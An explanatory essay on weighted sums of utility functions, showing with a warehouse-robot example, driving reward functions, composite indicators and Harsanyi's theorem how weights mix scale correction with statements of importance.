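# Weighted sums of utility functions: weights as scale correction and as statements of importance

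## What is a weighted sum of utilities, and what goes wrong when scales differ?

A weighted sum of utility functions combines several goals into one number. The designer writes each goal, or objective, as a function ui that gives every outcome a number, multiplies each function by a positive weight wi, and adds the products:

U = w1·u1 + w2·u2 + ... + wn·un

The option with the highest U counts as the best. Decision analysts have long used this method when several criteria matter at once. Machine learning researchers call it linear scalarisation because it turns a list of numbers into a single number, a scalar.

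Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical feedback on what it does. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a rule that maps each state of the world to a probability distribution over actions. In the notation of *Meta-Aligner* (2026), a language model's policy maps a query to a response. A reward is the number given for a single step, and a run's return is the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues call a function that scores a whole run a utility function, and they score a policy by its expected utility, the average over the runs it might produce. An objective is a utility function in this sense, and so is a weighted sum of several objectives.

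### Why alignment researchers work with several objectives

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, but there are a few reasons not to write those values as one objective from the start. Law, safety engineering and ethics each impose requirements, and a system that satisfies one set can still violate the others. Philosophers also disagree about what makes an outcome good. *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes up Isaiah Berlin's stronger argument that basic values such as liberty, equality, mercy and honesty have no common measure, and that knowing more would not give us one. If Berlin was right, no consistent utility function represents human values completely.

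The usual way to construct a utility function assumes that a person can compare any two options, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether anyone should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching age sixty.

Other reasons are practical. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both together. The combined models often did worse than the models trained for one objective. They also found neurons that promote one behaviour and often suppress the other. This is good evidence that the two goals interfere in trained networks, but it has little bearing on Berlin's claim, since goals can conflict and still have a common measure.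 *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) uses the term "alignment tax" for the loss of reasoning ability or helpfulness that can result from pushing up safety within a single reward. It proposes keeping the rewards as a list and exploring the trade-offs openly.

Some researchers also hope that several measures are harder to game than one. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and optimizing for several measures at once might weaken this effect. But that depends on combining them in a way that stops any one objective from dominating, which a plain sum does not do.

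A system with several objectives still has to choose one action at a time. According to *The Specification Trap*, it can do so through an implicit weighting, an arbitrary tie-break, or a human ruling on every decision. Designers usually choose an explicit weighting. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) calls the weighted sum the most common and straightforward technique, although non-linear alternatives exist. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, describe combining several objectives into a single score, with static or changing weights, as common practice for language models.

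*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) notes that any problem with fixed linear weights can be rewritten as an ordinary problem with one reward function, so the weighted sum expresses nothing that a single reward could not. It does let the designer write the trade-offs down, but whether the weights mean what the designer thinks they mean depends on the scales of the objectives.

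### A utility function has no natural unit

If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday, any three numbers in the right order will represent that ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show how choices under risk also reveal how far apart the options are in preference. We can offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the lottery is exactly as attractive as a sure trip to Bangkok. If this happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the utility scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75.

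The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, however. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok has to be 4. The new function, u′ = 4u + 1, represents the same preferences as the old one, over both sure trips and lotteries. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. Rescaling preserves the ratio of two differences, so on both scales the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three quarters of the step from Amsterdam to Cardiff. But it can change the size of each step, so there is no "unit of utility" that two different functions could share.

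This causes no problem until someone adds two such functions. Suppose two travellers both have the preferences above, and there is one trip to Cardiff and one to Bangkok to hand out. If both travellers' utilities are on the 0-to-1 scale, the total is 1.75 whoever goes where. If the first traveller's utilities are on the 1-to-5 scale instead, sending that traveller to Cardiff gives a total of 5.75 and sending them to Bangkok gives 5, although nobody's preferences have changed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Cardiff may be wonderful for one traveller and merely the least bad option for the other, and we cannot tell which is which from their preferences over lotteries. The same problem arises when a single designer adds two objectives. The comparison has to come from something other than the utility functions, and in a weighted sum only the weights can provide it.

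A line of algebra separates the harmless part of this freedom from the rest. Replace every ui by ai·ui + bi, and the sum becomes

Σ wi·(ai·ui + bi) = Σ (wi·ai)·ui + Σ wi·bi

The last term is the same for every policy, so the added constants cannot change which policy comes first. The multipliers can, because each ai has the same effect as changing the weight from wi to wi·ai.

In reinforcement learning, added constants cancel only when they are added once per run. A constant added to the reward at every step adds up to more over a long run than over a short one. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car that faces a stationary obstacle and loses a little reward for every moment without progress. If the wait is long enough, the accumulated loss exceeds the penalty for a collision, and crashing into the obstacle scores better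 than waiting.

### Three policies for a warehouse robot

Suppose a warehouse robot can follow one of three policies, with these results per hour:

| Policy | Parcels moved | Breakages |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 400 | 4 |
| Medium | 300 | 1 |
| Careful | 200 | 0 |

Let u1 be the number of parcels moved and u2 be minus the number of breakages. (Using the parcel count as a utility assumes that a sure 300 parcels is as good as a coin toss between 200 and 400, which we accept for simplicity.) With both weights equal to 1, Fast scores 396, Medium 299 and Careful 200.

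With equal weights, one breakage cancels out one moved parcel. Fast moves 100 more parcels than Medium and breaks three more things, so the sum counts it as a net gain of 97. This treats a broken item as no worse than moving one parcel an hour later, even though equal weights look even-handed. That trade-off comes from counting both parcels and breakages in ones, and nobody chose it.

Counting parcels in larger lots, with the weights still equal, gives other winners:

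| Parcels counted in | Fast | Medium | Careful | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single parcels | 396 | 299 | 200 | Fast |
| pallets of 50 | 4 | 5 | 4 | Medium |
| truckloads of 200 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 | Careful |

This is scale mismatch, where the numbers for different objectives differ in unit or spread, so one objective can dominate the sum for reasons unrelated to its importance. The dominance comes from the difference in spread. Between the best and worst policies, the parcel count varies by 200 and the breakage count by 4. If all three policies moved another 10,000 parcels an hour, u1 would be far higher, but the choice would stay the same because every policy's sum would rise by the same amount.

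A designer can get round the units by asking directly how many parcels are worth giving up to avoid one breakage. Call the answer k. It is an exchange rate between the two objectives, and the sum becomes

U = parcels − k·breakages

Fast beats Medium by 100 − 3k, which is positive when k is below 33.3. Medium beats Careful by 100 − k. So Fast wins for k below 33.3, Medium for k from 33.3 to 100, and Careful for k above 100, with ties at the two boundaries. The rows of the second table correspond to k = 1, k = 50 and k = 200.

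Unlike a bare weight, k is a quantity a warehouse manager can estimate. If moving a parcel earns 2 euros and the average breakage costs 90 euros, then k is 90/2 = 45 and the robot should follow Medium.

### Only ratios matter, and every weight must be positive

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies U by that number and doesn't change the ranking of the policies. With n weights there are therefore only n − 1 numbers to choose, so with two weights there is only one. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), which balances an agent's task against its compliance with norms, sets the first weight to 1 for this reason and leaves a single number, w, to find. In the robot's case that number is k.

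Another convention makes the weights sum to 1. *Meta-Aligner* does this and describes each weight as the "relative importance" of its objective. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* lists as an advantage of the weighted sum that people can state their preferences as percentages. Reading the weights this way is badly misleading when they apply to the robot's raw counts. Medium has the highest weighted sum only when the weight on breakages is between about 0.971 and 0.990, which correspond to exchange rates of 33.3 and 100. If a designer gives breakages 90 per cent of the total weight, k is only 9 and Fast scores highest.

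A negative weight on u2 would reward the robot for breaking things, and a weight of zero would give 400 parcels with four breakages the same sum as 400 parcels with forty. Positive weights prevent both problems. They also guarantee that the policy with the highest sum lies on the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another. If policy B did at least as well as policy A on every objective and better on one, every term in B's sum would be at least as large as the matching term in A's, and one would be larger, so A could not have the highest sum.

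*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) relies on this classical result and credits it to Miettinen (1999). For the robot, the result means that a fourth policy with 300 parcels and two breakages could never come first, because Medium moves as many parcels and breaks fewer. The guarantee is weak, though, because Fast, Medium and Careful are all on the front, and each of them wins under some positive weights.

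### Exchange rates in published driving rewards

A bad exchange rate is easy to spot with two objectives and three policies. It is harder to spot in the reward functions that researchers actually use, which may add up terms for speed, lane position, comfort and collisions. Knox and colleagues looked at 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the scores of a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination and of a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the drive that crashed the higher score.

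A second test measures the exchange rate itself. It asks what probability p of completing the trip would make a gamble between a completed trip and a crash exactly as good as staying parked:

G(parked) = p·G(completed) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Here G is the score of a whole drive. In an invented example, staying parked scores 0, a completed trip scores 1 and a crash scores −10. The equation gives p = 10/11, so even with this seemingly severe penalty, driving is worthwhile as long as the car completes more than ten trips for every crash.

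Knox and colleagues converted the indifference points of the nine published functions into kilometres per collision and compared them with American accident figures. Even the strictest function allowed a car to crash about 2,000 times as often per kilometre as their rough estimate for a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so road-safety standards don't apply to it.

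A light collision penalty can be useful during training. Under a heavy penalty, a learner that still drives badly may correctly find that its best option is to stay parked, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving gets better. The low penalty is then a temporary aid to learning and doesn't change the exchange rate in the final objective.

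Abouelazm and colleagues remark that a hand-set collision penalty is often difficult to interpret because it depends so heavily on the magnitude of the other rewards and penalties. *MORAL* (2022), which learns its weights from people's preferences, describes finding weights for rewards on highly different scales as a challenge for many methods. Designers often adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks right. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had written a linear reward function and then changed its weights or terms by trial and error until the trained car drove satisfactorily. A weight chosen this way both corrects for scale and expresses importance, and one cannot tell from the number alone how much of it is due to each.

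## Can one weight both fix the scale and say how much an objective matters?

A single weight can do both jobs, because the two jobs multiply. Call si the normaliser of objective i: a number that divides the objective to make its scale comparable with the others, such as the gap between its best and worst values. Call pi its priority: the designer's statement of how much the objective matters on that common scale. Then

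U = Σ pi·(ui/si) = Σ wi·ui, where wi = pi/si

Reading the weight afterwards is harder. The warehouse robot gives up 45 parcels to avoid one breakage, so its weights are 1 and 45. Designers could reach these weights from very different priorities, depending on what they divided by:

| Normaliser | Parcels divided by | Breakages divided by | Priority of parcels | Priority of breakages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
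| None (raw counts) | 1 | 1 | 2% | 98% |
| Gap between best and worst policy | 200 | 4 | 53% | 47% |
| Highest count of any policy | 400 | 4 | 69% | 31% |

The robot behaves the same way in every row. But a designer who worked from raw counts would say that breakages are almost all that matters, while one who divided by the highest counts would say that parcels matter more than twice as much as breakages.

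### What an observer can learn from choices

The same point holds for any weighted sum. Rescaling an objective has the same effect as changing its weight, so the two changes can cancel out. For any positive a, (w1/a)·(a·u1) equals w1·u1 for every outcome, so no choice could distinguish the two descriptions. Likewise, multiplying both pi and si by the same number leaves wi unchanged, and that number can differ between objectives. Someone who knew everything the robot would ever choose could work out the n − 1 ratios between its weights but none of the n normalisers, and each set of normalisers goes with its own set of priorities.

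In practice an observer usually learns less than that. Someone who sees the robot follow Medium learns only that its exchange rate k lies between 33.3 and 100. Inferring outcomes from weights is easier. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) proves that, for all but a negligible set of weights, options that tie for best also tie on every objective. For the robot, the only exceptions are the two endpoints of that range.

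The distinction between scale correction and importance matters when someone inspects the weights to find out what the designers cared about, or copies them into a system whose objectives have different scales. It doesn't matter to a system that already makes the right trade-offs. Technical texts give conflicting advice on how to read the weights. *Multi-objective Optimization* (2023) says their relative size generally reflects the relative importance of the objectives. *Optimization Toolbox* (2005), a software manual, warns that a weight need not correspond to an objective's importance. Part of the disagreement is about what "importance" means.

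### Three meanings of importance

One meaning of importance is the exchange rate per unit. A breakage offsets 45 parcels, so in this sense breakages are 45 times as important. But if we count parcels in pallets of 50, a breakage offsets 0.9 pallets, and breakages become slightly less important than parcels.

A decision analyst would more likely ask about the swing, which is the improvement in an objective from its worst to its best level among the policies considered. Going from 200 to 400 parcels is worth 200 parcels. Going from four breakages to none is worth 4 × 45 = 180 parcels. By this measure parcels matter a little more, whatever units we use, although adding or removing a policy can change the answer.

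An objective's importance can also mean its influence, the share of the variation in the total score that comes from that objective. Suppose the robot follows Medium all week and the manager records its score every hour. Parcels vary with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10, breakages vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the two vary independently. Parcels contribute 1² × 10² = 100 to the variance of the score and breakages contribute 45² × 1² = 2,025, so about 95 per cent of the variance comes from breakages.

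| Meaning of importance | Parcels | Breakages |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of one unit, in parcels | 1 | 45 |
| Worth of the full swing, in parcels | 200 | 180 |
| Share of the hourly variation in the total | 5% | 95% |

All three rows describe the same robot with the same pair of weights, but the meaning of a priority depends heavily on the normaliser. With raw counts, a priority expresses the worth of one unit. If the designer divides by the range, it expresses the worth of a swing across that range. If the designer divides by the standard deviation, the squares of the priorities are proportional to influence, as long as the objectives vary independently.

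Even specialists use "importance" for more than one of these meanings. Kovacic's *Step 5*, a set of European Commission training slides on weighting, calls relative importance "explicit importance" and the trade-off between indicators "implicit importance".

### Stated weights and actual influence

Composite indicators, such as university league tables and indices of national development, can show a gap between stated and actual importance because their makers publish the weights. Most are weighted sums. Some makers give experts 100 tokens and ask them to put more on the more important variables, which treats weights as pure statements of importance. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) compared the published weights of six indicators with the influence of each variable.

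They define influence as the fraction by which the variance of the total would fall, on average, if one could hold the variable fixed. When the variables are uncorrelated, this comes to

influence of i = wi²·vi / Σ wj²·vj

where vi is the variance of variable i. Because the formula squares the weight, a variable with twice the weight of another has four times its influence even when their variances are equal.

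Their introductory example is a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one third on each. If publications have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1, and none of them are correlated, publications have an influence of 7/9 and the others 1/9 each. (The 2011 text mistakenly prints 1/63 for the smaller shares, but its own formula gives 1/9.) The dean can equalize these influences by dividing each variable by its standard deviation. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, publications then have an influence of 0.227 and the other two have 0.657 each. These numbers add up to more than 1 because the influences of teaching and administration overlap. Publications have about a third of the influence of teaching, despite equal weights and equal scales, because people who score well on teaching tend to score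 well on administration too.

Real indicators have the same problem. The 2009 Human Development Index gave a weight of one third to income per head and one ninth to enrolment in education, but Paruolo and colleagues found that their influences across 142 countries were nearly equal, at 0.84 and 0.81. All four variables in the index were strongly correlated, so each ranked the countries in roughly the same way, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo studied a 2008 university ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement, rescaling the influences to add up to 100 per cent. The ratio of staff to students had a weight of 20 per cent but an influence of 9 per cent, and recruiters' opinions had a weight of 10 per cent but an influence of 24 per cent.

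The gap was widest in the Sustainable Society Index, which gave equal weights to "Sustainable Use of Resources" and "Sustainable World". Holding the first fixed would have removed about two thirds of the index's variance, and holding the second fixed only about a tenth. The three equally weighted parts of the 2010 Human Development Index were much closer in influence, with values between 0.84 and 0.90. That index multiplied its parts instead of adding them, but Paruolo and colleagues found that a sum would also have been balanced, since the parts had similar variances and correlations.

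For five of the six indicators, Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would make influence proportional to stated importance. For four of the five, the only solution contained a negative weight, so no set of positive weights would work. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, where "Sustainable Use of Resources" would need a weight of 0.16 and "Sustainable World" a weight of 0.41. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, later developed a numerical search for the best available weights. They also split each variable's influence into a part that comes from its correlation with other variables and a part that does not. If nearly all of a variable's influence comes from correlation, changing its weight may have very little effect.

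These results are strong evidence against reading weights as influence, but weaker evidence that the makers chose the wrong weights. A mismatch between weights and influence is not a mistake if the maker meant the weights as exchange rates. Influence depends on the countries or universities in the sample. If every country had the same life expectancy, life expectancy would have no influence, however much people valued living longer. The comparison is also a little unfair to unequal weights. Paruolo and colleagues compare ratios of weights with ratios of influence, so they would find a discrepancy even for two independent variables on identical scales, where weights of 2 and 1 give influences in the ratio 4 to 1.

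Influence is especially misleading when objectives conflict. Across the robot's three policies, parcels and breakages rise together, so gains in one term of the sum mostly cancel losses in the other. The squared correlation with the total is 0.13 for parcels and below 0.01 for breakages. By this measure neither seems to matter much, although removing either one would change the robot's choice. Two objectives always conflict along a Pareto front. Becker and colleagues regard negative correlations between the variables of an index as a sign of a conceptual problem, and recall earlier advice to publish such variables side by side instead of adding them. The designer of an AI system often can't take that advice, because conflict between the objectives is why the system needs weights.

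Weights do work purely as importance in a method that Saltelli and colleagues describe, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. It compares options in pairs and gives each option the full weight of every objective on which it is better, whatever the margin. No normaliser is necessary, because rescaling an objective never changes which option is better on it. But the margins often matter. If breakages have more than half of the weight, the robot must follow Careful, even if Careful moved only one parcel an hour.

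### Revising weights when the range changes

If weights apply to objectives on 0-to-1 scales, they express the worth of swings from 0 to 1, so they have to change whenever the range of options changes. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, illustrate this with a choice of flat. Suppose a tenant values a drop in rent from $300 to $280 exactly as much as a drop in the distance to work from 15 miles to 5. The $20 covers 10 points on a 100-point rent scale, and the 10 miles cover 50 points on a 100-point distance scale. Rent then needs five times the weight of distance to make the two improvements equal. If 15 and 5 miles were the worst and best distances on offer, the same 10 miles would cover all 100 points, and rent would need ten times the weight, even though the tenant's preferences had not changed.

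They derive a general rule from the requirement that an improvement should add as much to the total after the change of range as before it. Let ui be the old 0-to-1 function and ui′ the new one. Both measure differences in the same preference, so for any two levels x and y that appear in both ranges,

ui(x) − ui(y) = Ti·[ui′(x) − ui′(y)]

If the new range lies within the old one, we can take x and y to be its best and worst levels. The bracket is then 1, so Ti is the new range of utility divided by the old one. Ti is below 1 when the range shrinks and above 1 when it grows. Multiplying both sides by wi shows that an improvement keeps its value if its new weight is Ti·wi. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1 again:

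wi′ = Ti·wi / Σ Tj·wj

For the robot, the weights on 0-to-1 scales are 200/380 = 0.526 for parcels and 180/380 = 0.474 for breakages. Medium has a score of 0.618, ahead of Fast with 0.526 and Careful with 0.474. Now suppose the manager withdraws Careful, which the robot wasn't following anyway. Parcels now range from 300 to 400, half the old range, so T1 = 0.5. Breakages range from 1 to 4, three quarters of the old range, so T2 = 0.75. The revised weights are

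w1′ = 0.263 / (0.263 + 0.355) = 0.426

w2′ = 0.355 / (0.263 + 0.355) = 0.574

On the new scales, Fast is best on parcels and worst on breakages, and Medium is the reverse. So Medium scores 0.574, Fast scores 0.426, and the robot still chooses Medium. If the designer rescaled the objectives but kept the old weights, Fast would win by 0.526 to 0.474. The exchange rate would have fallen from 45 parcels per breakage to 30 without anyone deciding that breakages mattered less. Someone who wanted to keep "the same priorities" could easily make this mistake, because the weights would not have changed.

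Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt report that Otway and Edwards applied the formula in 1977 to an evaluation of nuclear waste disposal sites, because the experts had set their weights for ranges that were often much wider than those of the actual sites. The utility functions were straight lines, so comparing ranges in physical units was enough. When a utility function is curved, halving the physical range may not halve the range of utility, so Ti has to be calculated from the utilities.

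### Weights as local rates of exchange

So far the exchange rate has been a constant 45, but a real warehouse might tolerate its first breakage of the hour much better than its tenth. Suppose the designer's full preferences are a smooth function V of all the objectives. Near any one point, V behaves almost like a weighted sum:

change in V ≈ Σ (∂V/∂ui)·(change in ui)

The weights are the partial derivatives of V at that point, and their ratios are the rates at which the designer would trade one objective for another there. The engineers Marler and Arora, whom *Multi-objective Optimization* cites on the limits of the method, understand weights this way. On this view, a weight can be right for small changes around one outcome and wrong elsewhere.

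In *A Comparison of Various Aggregation Functions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov (2021) apply a constant rate of exchange between benefit and safety to the assessment of drugs. They put both on 0-to-1 scales, with weight w on benefit and 1 − w on safety. If w is 0.25, a drug with 10 percentage points more risk needs 30 points more benefit to get the same score. This rate is the same whether the drug does almost nothing or works for almost everyone, and a drug with no benefit can score highest if it is safe enough.

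One alternative they study raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The exchange rate between benefit and safety then depends on the scores, even when the weights are fixed. With both weights at one half, the gain in benefit that makes up for a small loss of safety is the loss multiplied by the ratio of benefit to safety. When both scores are 0.5, the gain must equal the loss, as in an equally weighted sum. When benefit is 0.1 and safety is 0.9, a gain one-ninth the size of the loss is enough.

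A designer who fixes the weights in advance therefore needs to know roughly where the system will end up. *Optimization Toolbox* illustrates this geometrically for two objectives. The weights set the slope of a straight line, and the solution is the point where the line touches the boundary of what is attainable. If the boundary is smooth, it has the same slope as the line at that point, so the ratio of the weights equals the rate at which the system can trade one objective for the other there. How much of each objective the designer gets also depends on the shape of the boundary. For the robot, raising k from 33 to 34 results in 100 fewer parcels an hour and three fewer breakages, but raising it from 34 to 99 changes nothing. *Multi-objective Optimization* warns that weights which looked satisfactory beforehand can lead to an unacceptable solution, and that the designer may have to solve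 the problem again with new ones.

### One weight for strength and for urgency

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a different way for weights to serve two purposes. He wants to build a person's utility function from "partial preferences". *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* explains these as simple statements that A is better than B, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time.

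Armstrong's earlier method put all partial preferences on a common scale and added them with weights. This counted some preferences twice. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, each with weight 1, the sum puts A one unit above C. If the person also mentions preferring A to C, again with weight 1, the gap grows to 2, although that preference already followed from the other two. The dean's index had a similar problem when teaching and administration overlapped.

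The newer method treats each weight as a target difference in utility. If H is preferred to G with weight wi, the target is U(H) − U(G) = wi. When the targets conflict, the method uses the U that minimizes the sum of the squared misses. In the example with A, B and C, the gap between A and C is 4/3, which lies between the target of 1 from the direct comparison and the total of 2 from the other two comparisons.

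The method then uses the weight a second time, multiplying each preference's squared miss by it. So a low weight means both that H is only slightly better than G and that the person doesn't much care about getting H. Armstrong accepts that the two could differ in other agents, but thinks they generally go together in humans. Neither use corrects for scale, which the method has already dealt with.

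Cravings are a good test. Suppose a smoker feels a strong pull towards a cigarette, with a strength of 10, and a mild preference for going without, with a strength of 2. On reflection the smoker cares a great deal about satisfying the mild preference and very little about satisfying the craving, say 9 against 1. If we keep strength and urgency separate, the gap in utility between smoking and abstaining is the average of the two strengths, weighted by urgency:

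(1 × 10 − 9 × 2) / (1 + 9) = −0.8

The smoker does slightly better by abstaining. With only one weight per preference, we have to choose between the two numbers. Using the strengths gives (10² − 2²)/(10 + 2) = 8, which clearly favors smoking. Using the urgencies gives (1² − 9²)/(1 + 9) = −8, which correctly favors abstaining but makes the gap ten times too large. That error could matter when the system has to compare abstaining with something else the smoker wants.

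One possible reply draws on Armstrong's research agenda, which sorts preferences into levels and lets the higher ones shape how the lower ones combine. The smoker's wish not to give in to cravings could then reduce the weight of the craving. But if each preference has only one number, lowering the craving's urgency also means recording it as weak, when the smoker's difficulty is that it is strong.

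## What justifies adding weighted objectives at all?

A designer who knows the right exchange rate between two objectives could still combine them without adding them, for instance by multiplying them or by looking only at the worse of the two. There are two standard arguments for adding. One applies to a single person whose preferences meet a certain condition. The other, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, applies to a planner who acts for several people. Both start from choices between gambles, and their central step is almost the same.

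### One designer with several objectives

Suppose the warehouse manager needs a robot for a one-hour job and has two on offer. How each robot performs depends on the toss of a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 400 parcels, 0 breakages | 200 parcels, 4 breakages |
| Robot B | 400 parcels, 4 breakages | 200 parcels, 0 breakages |

Robots A and B each have an even chance of 400 or 200 parcels in an hour and an even chance of zero or four breakages. A's breakages come in its 200-parcel hours, while B's come in its 400-parcel hours. If each breakage counts as a loss of 45 parcels, A scores 400 or 20 and B scores 220 or 200, so both average 210. They would tie at any other exchange rate too. A manager who wants to avoid a very bad hour will prefer B, but no choice of weights can express that preference.

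Preferences satisfy additive independence if the person is always indifferent between two gambles like these, which give each objective, taken separately, the same chances. Peter Fishburn defined the condition through such pairs of gambles in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) and proved that the utility function must then be a sum. With two objectives the proof is short. Let u(x, y) be the person's utility for level x of one objective and y of the other, and set u(x0, y0) = 0 for some starting levels. A coin toss between (x, y) and (x0, y0) must be exactly as good as one between (x, y0) and (x0, y), so

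½·u(x, y) + ½·u(x0, y0) = ½·u(x, y0) + ½·u(x0, y)

u(x, y) = u(x, y0) + u(x0, y)

The first term on the right-hand side depends only on x and the second only on y. If we put each term on a 0-to-1 scale, its weight is the value of its swing from worst to best.

Preferences that violate the condition are easy to find. A coin toss for a pair of shoes or nothing gives the same chance of each shoe as a coin toss for either the left shoe or the right one, but people would prefer the first because the shoes are worth more together. People can also prefer the second kind of gamble, as the manager does. Von Winterfeldt (1976), in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*, offered people even-chance gambles for gasoline and ground beef. They tended to prefer gambles with balanced outcomes to those with extreme ones, even when each amount of each good was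 equally likely in both gambles. This preference persisted under different instructions and ways of answering. His subjects also favoured whichever gamble they had earlier matched to a standard, which suggests that some of their stated indifferences were unreliable, but that bias doesn't explain the preference for balanced outcomes.

Later experiments found that the pattern depends on the setting. In *Risk Preferences for Gains and Losses in Multiple Objective Decision Making*, people choosing between risky streams of cash showed the same aversion for gains but not for losses. People choosing between jobs showed it for both, and more strongly for losses.

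Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives describes a weaker condition, utility independence. It requires only that someone's preferences between gambles on one objective stay the same whatever the fixed level of the other. With both objectives on 0-to-1 scales, the utility function then has the form

u = k1·u1 + k2·u2 + (1 − k1 − k2)·u1·u2

The product term disappears when k1 and k2 add up to 1, which leaves the weighted sum. For the manager who prefers B, k1 and k2 add up to more than 1, so doing well on one objective makes success on the other less valuable.

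A sum can represent someone's ranking of riskless choices under milder conditions, but if only those conditions hold, it may rank gambles wrongly. Von Winterfeldt reviews experiments from the early 1970s in which additive models correlated with people's overall judgements at 0.8 or 0.9. These correlations support additivity less than they seem to, because a sum approximates many other functions well when more of each objective is always better and the judgements are noisy. They do suggest that a sum can be a good enough approximation when the stakes are modest. Von Winterfeldt recommends testing the independence condition before relying on an additive model in a system that acts under uncertainty.

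### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a planner who has to rank lotteries over outcomes that affect several people. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so the person ranks lotteries by the average of some utility function ui.
2. The planner's preferences satisfy the same axioms, with a utility function U.
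3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that U = w1·u1 + ... + wn·un + b, for some weights and some constant b. These premises don't guarantee positive weights, since a planner who ranked lotteries against everyone's wishes would also be indifferent whenever they all were. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) explain in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* that positive weights require the stronger premise that the planner prefers any lottery that someone prefers and nobody opposes.

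Suppose there are two people and four possible outcomes. In outcome O both people have a utility of 0, and in C both have a utility of 1. In A the first person has a utility of 1 and the second has 0, and in B the reverse is true. A coin toss between A and B gives each person an expected utility of ½, and so does a coin toss between O and C. Both people are indifferent between the two coin tosses, so the planner must be too. If U is the planner's utility and U(O) = 0, it follows that U(C) = U(A) + U(B). This is the same argument as the one for additive independence, with people in place of objectives.

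With finitely many outcomes, we can write each utility function as a list of numbers, one per outcome. Let d be the list of differences in probability between two lotteries, so its entries add up to zero. Person i is indifferent between the lotteries when d is at right angles to ui, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to zero. Pareto indifference then requires that any d at right angles to the list (1, ..., 1) and to every ui is also at right angles to U. By a standard result in linear algebra, U must then be a combination of those lists, so it is a weighted sum of the ui plus a constant, as the theorem states. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, but several later authors supplied correct ones.

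The premises don't have to hold exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a rule that violates the Pareto principle only slightly is still close to a weighted sum.

A more serious doubt is whether a planner should satisfy the axioms of expected utility at all. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond pointed out that they leave no room for fairness in how a decision is made. If two patients need the only dose of a drug and the planner is indifferent about who gets it, the axioms make a coin toss no better than handing it to one of them. Many people would prefer the toss, because it gives both patients a chance.

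### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem holds for any utility functions that represent people's preferences. As with the robot's objectives, a change of weight can cancel a change of scale. If we multiply the first person's utilities by ten, a planner with weights of 1 and 1 can be described equally well by weights of 0.1 and 1. Equal weights mean equal treatment only if something else, such as a rule that gives everyone's utility the same range, has fixed the scales. Greaves therefore accepts, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, although Harsanyi claimed to have justified the ordinary form, in which everyone's wellbeing counts equally.

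The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that John Harsanyi's theorem does not justify adding up people's wellbeing. Expected-utility functions describe people's choices between lotteries, and their wellbeing might follow a different scale. Suppose two cautious people each have an expected-utility function equal to the square root of their wellbeing. A planner can give both a wellbeing of 9, or give one of them 25 and the other 0. A planner who adds their expected-utility functions with equal weights chooses the equal outcome, because its total is 6 rather than 5. A utilitarian chooses the unequal outcome, because its total wellbeing is 25 rather than 18. Sen concluded that the theorem yields "only linearity".

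Weymark added that even the linearity depends on how we choose to represent preferences. The functions U and e^U rank sure outcomes the same way, but if U is a sum, e^U is a product. We get a sum because we require functions whose expected values rank lotteries.

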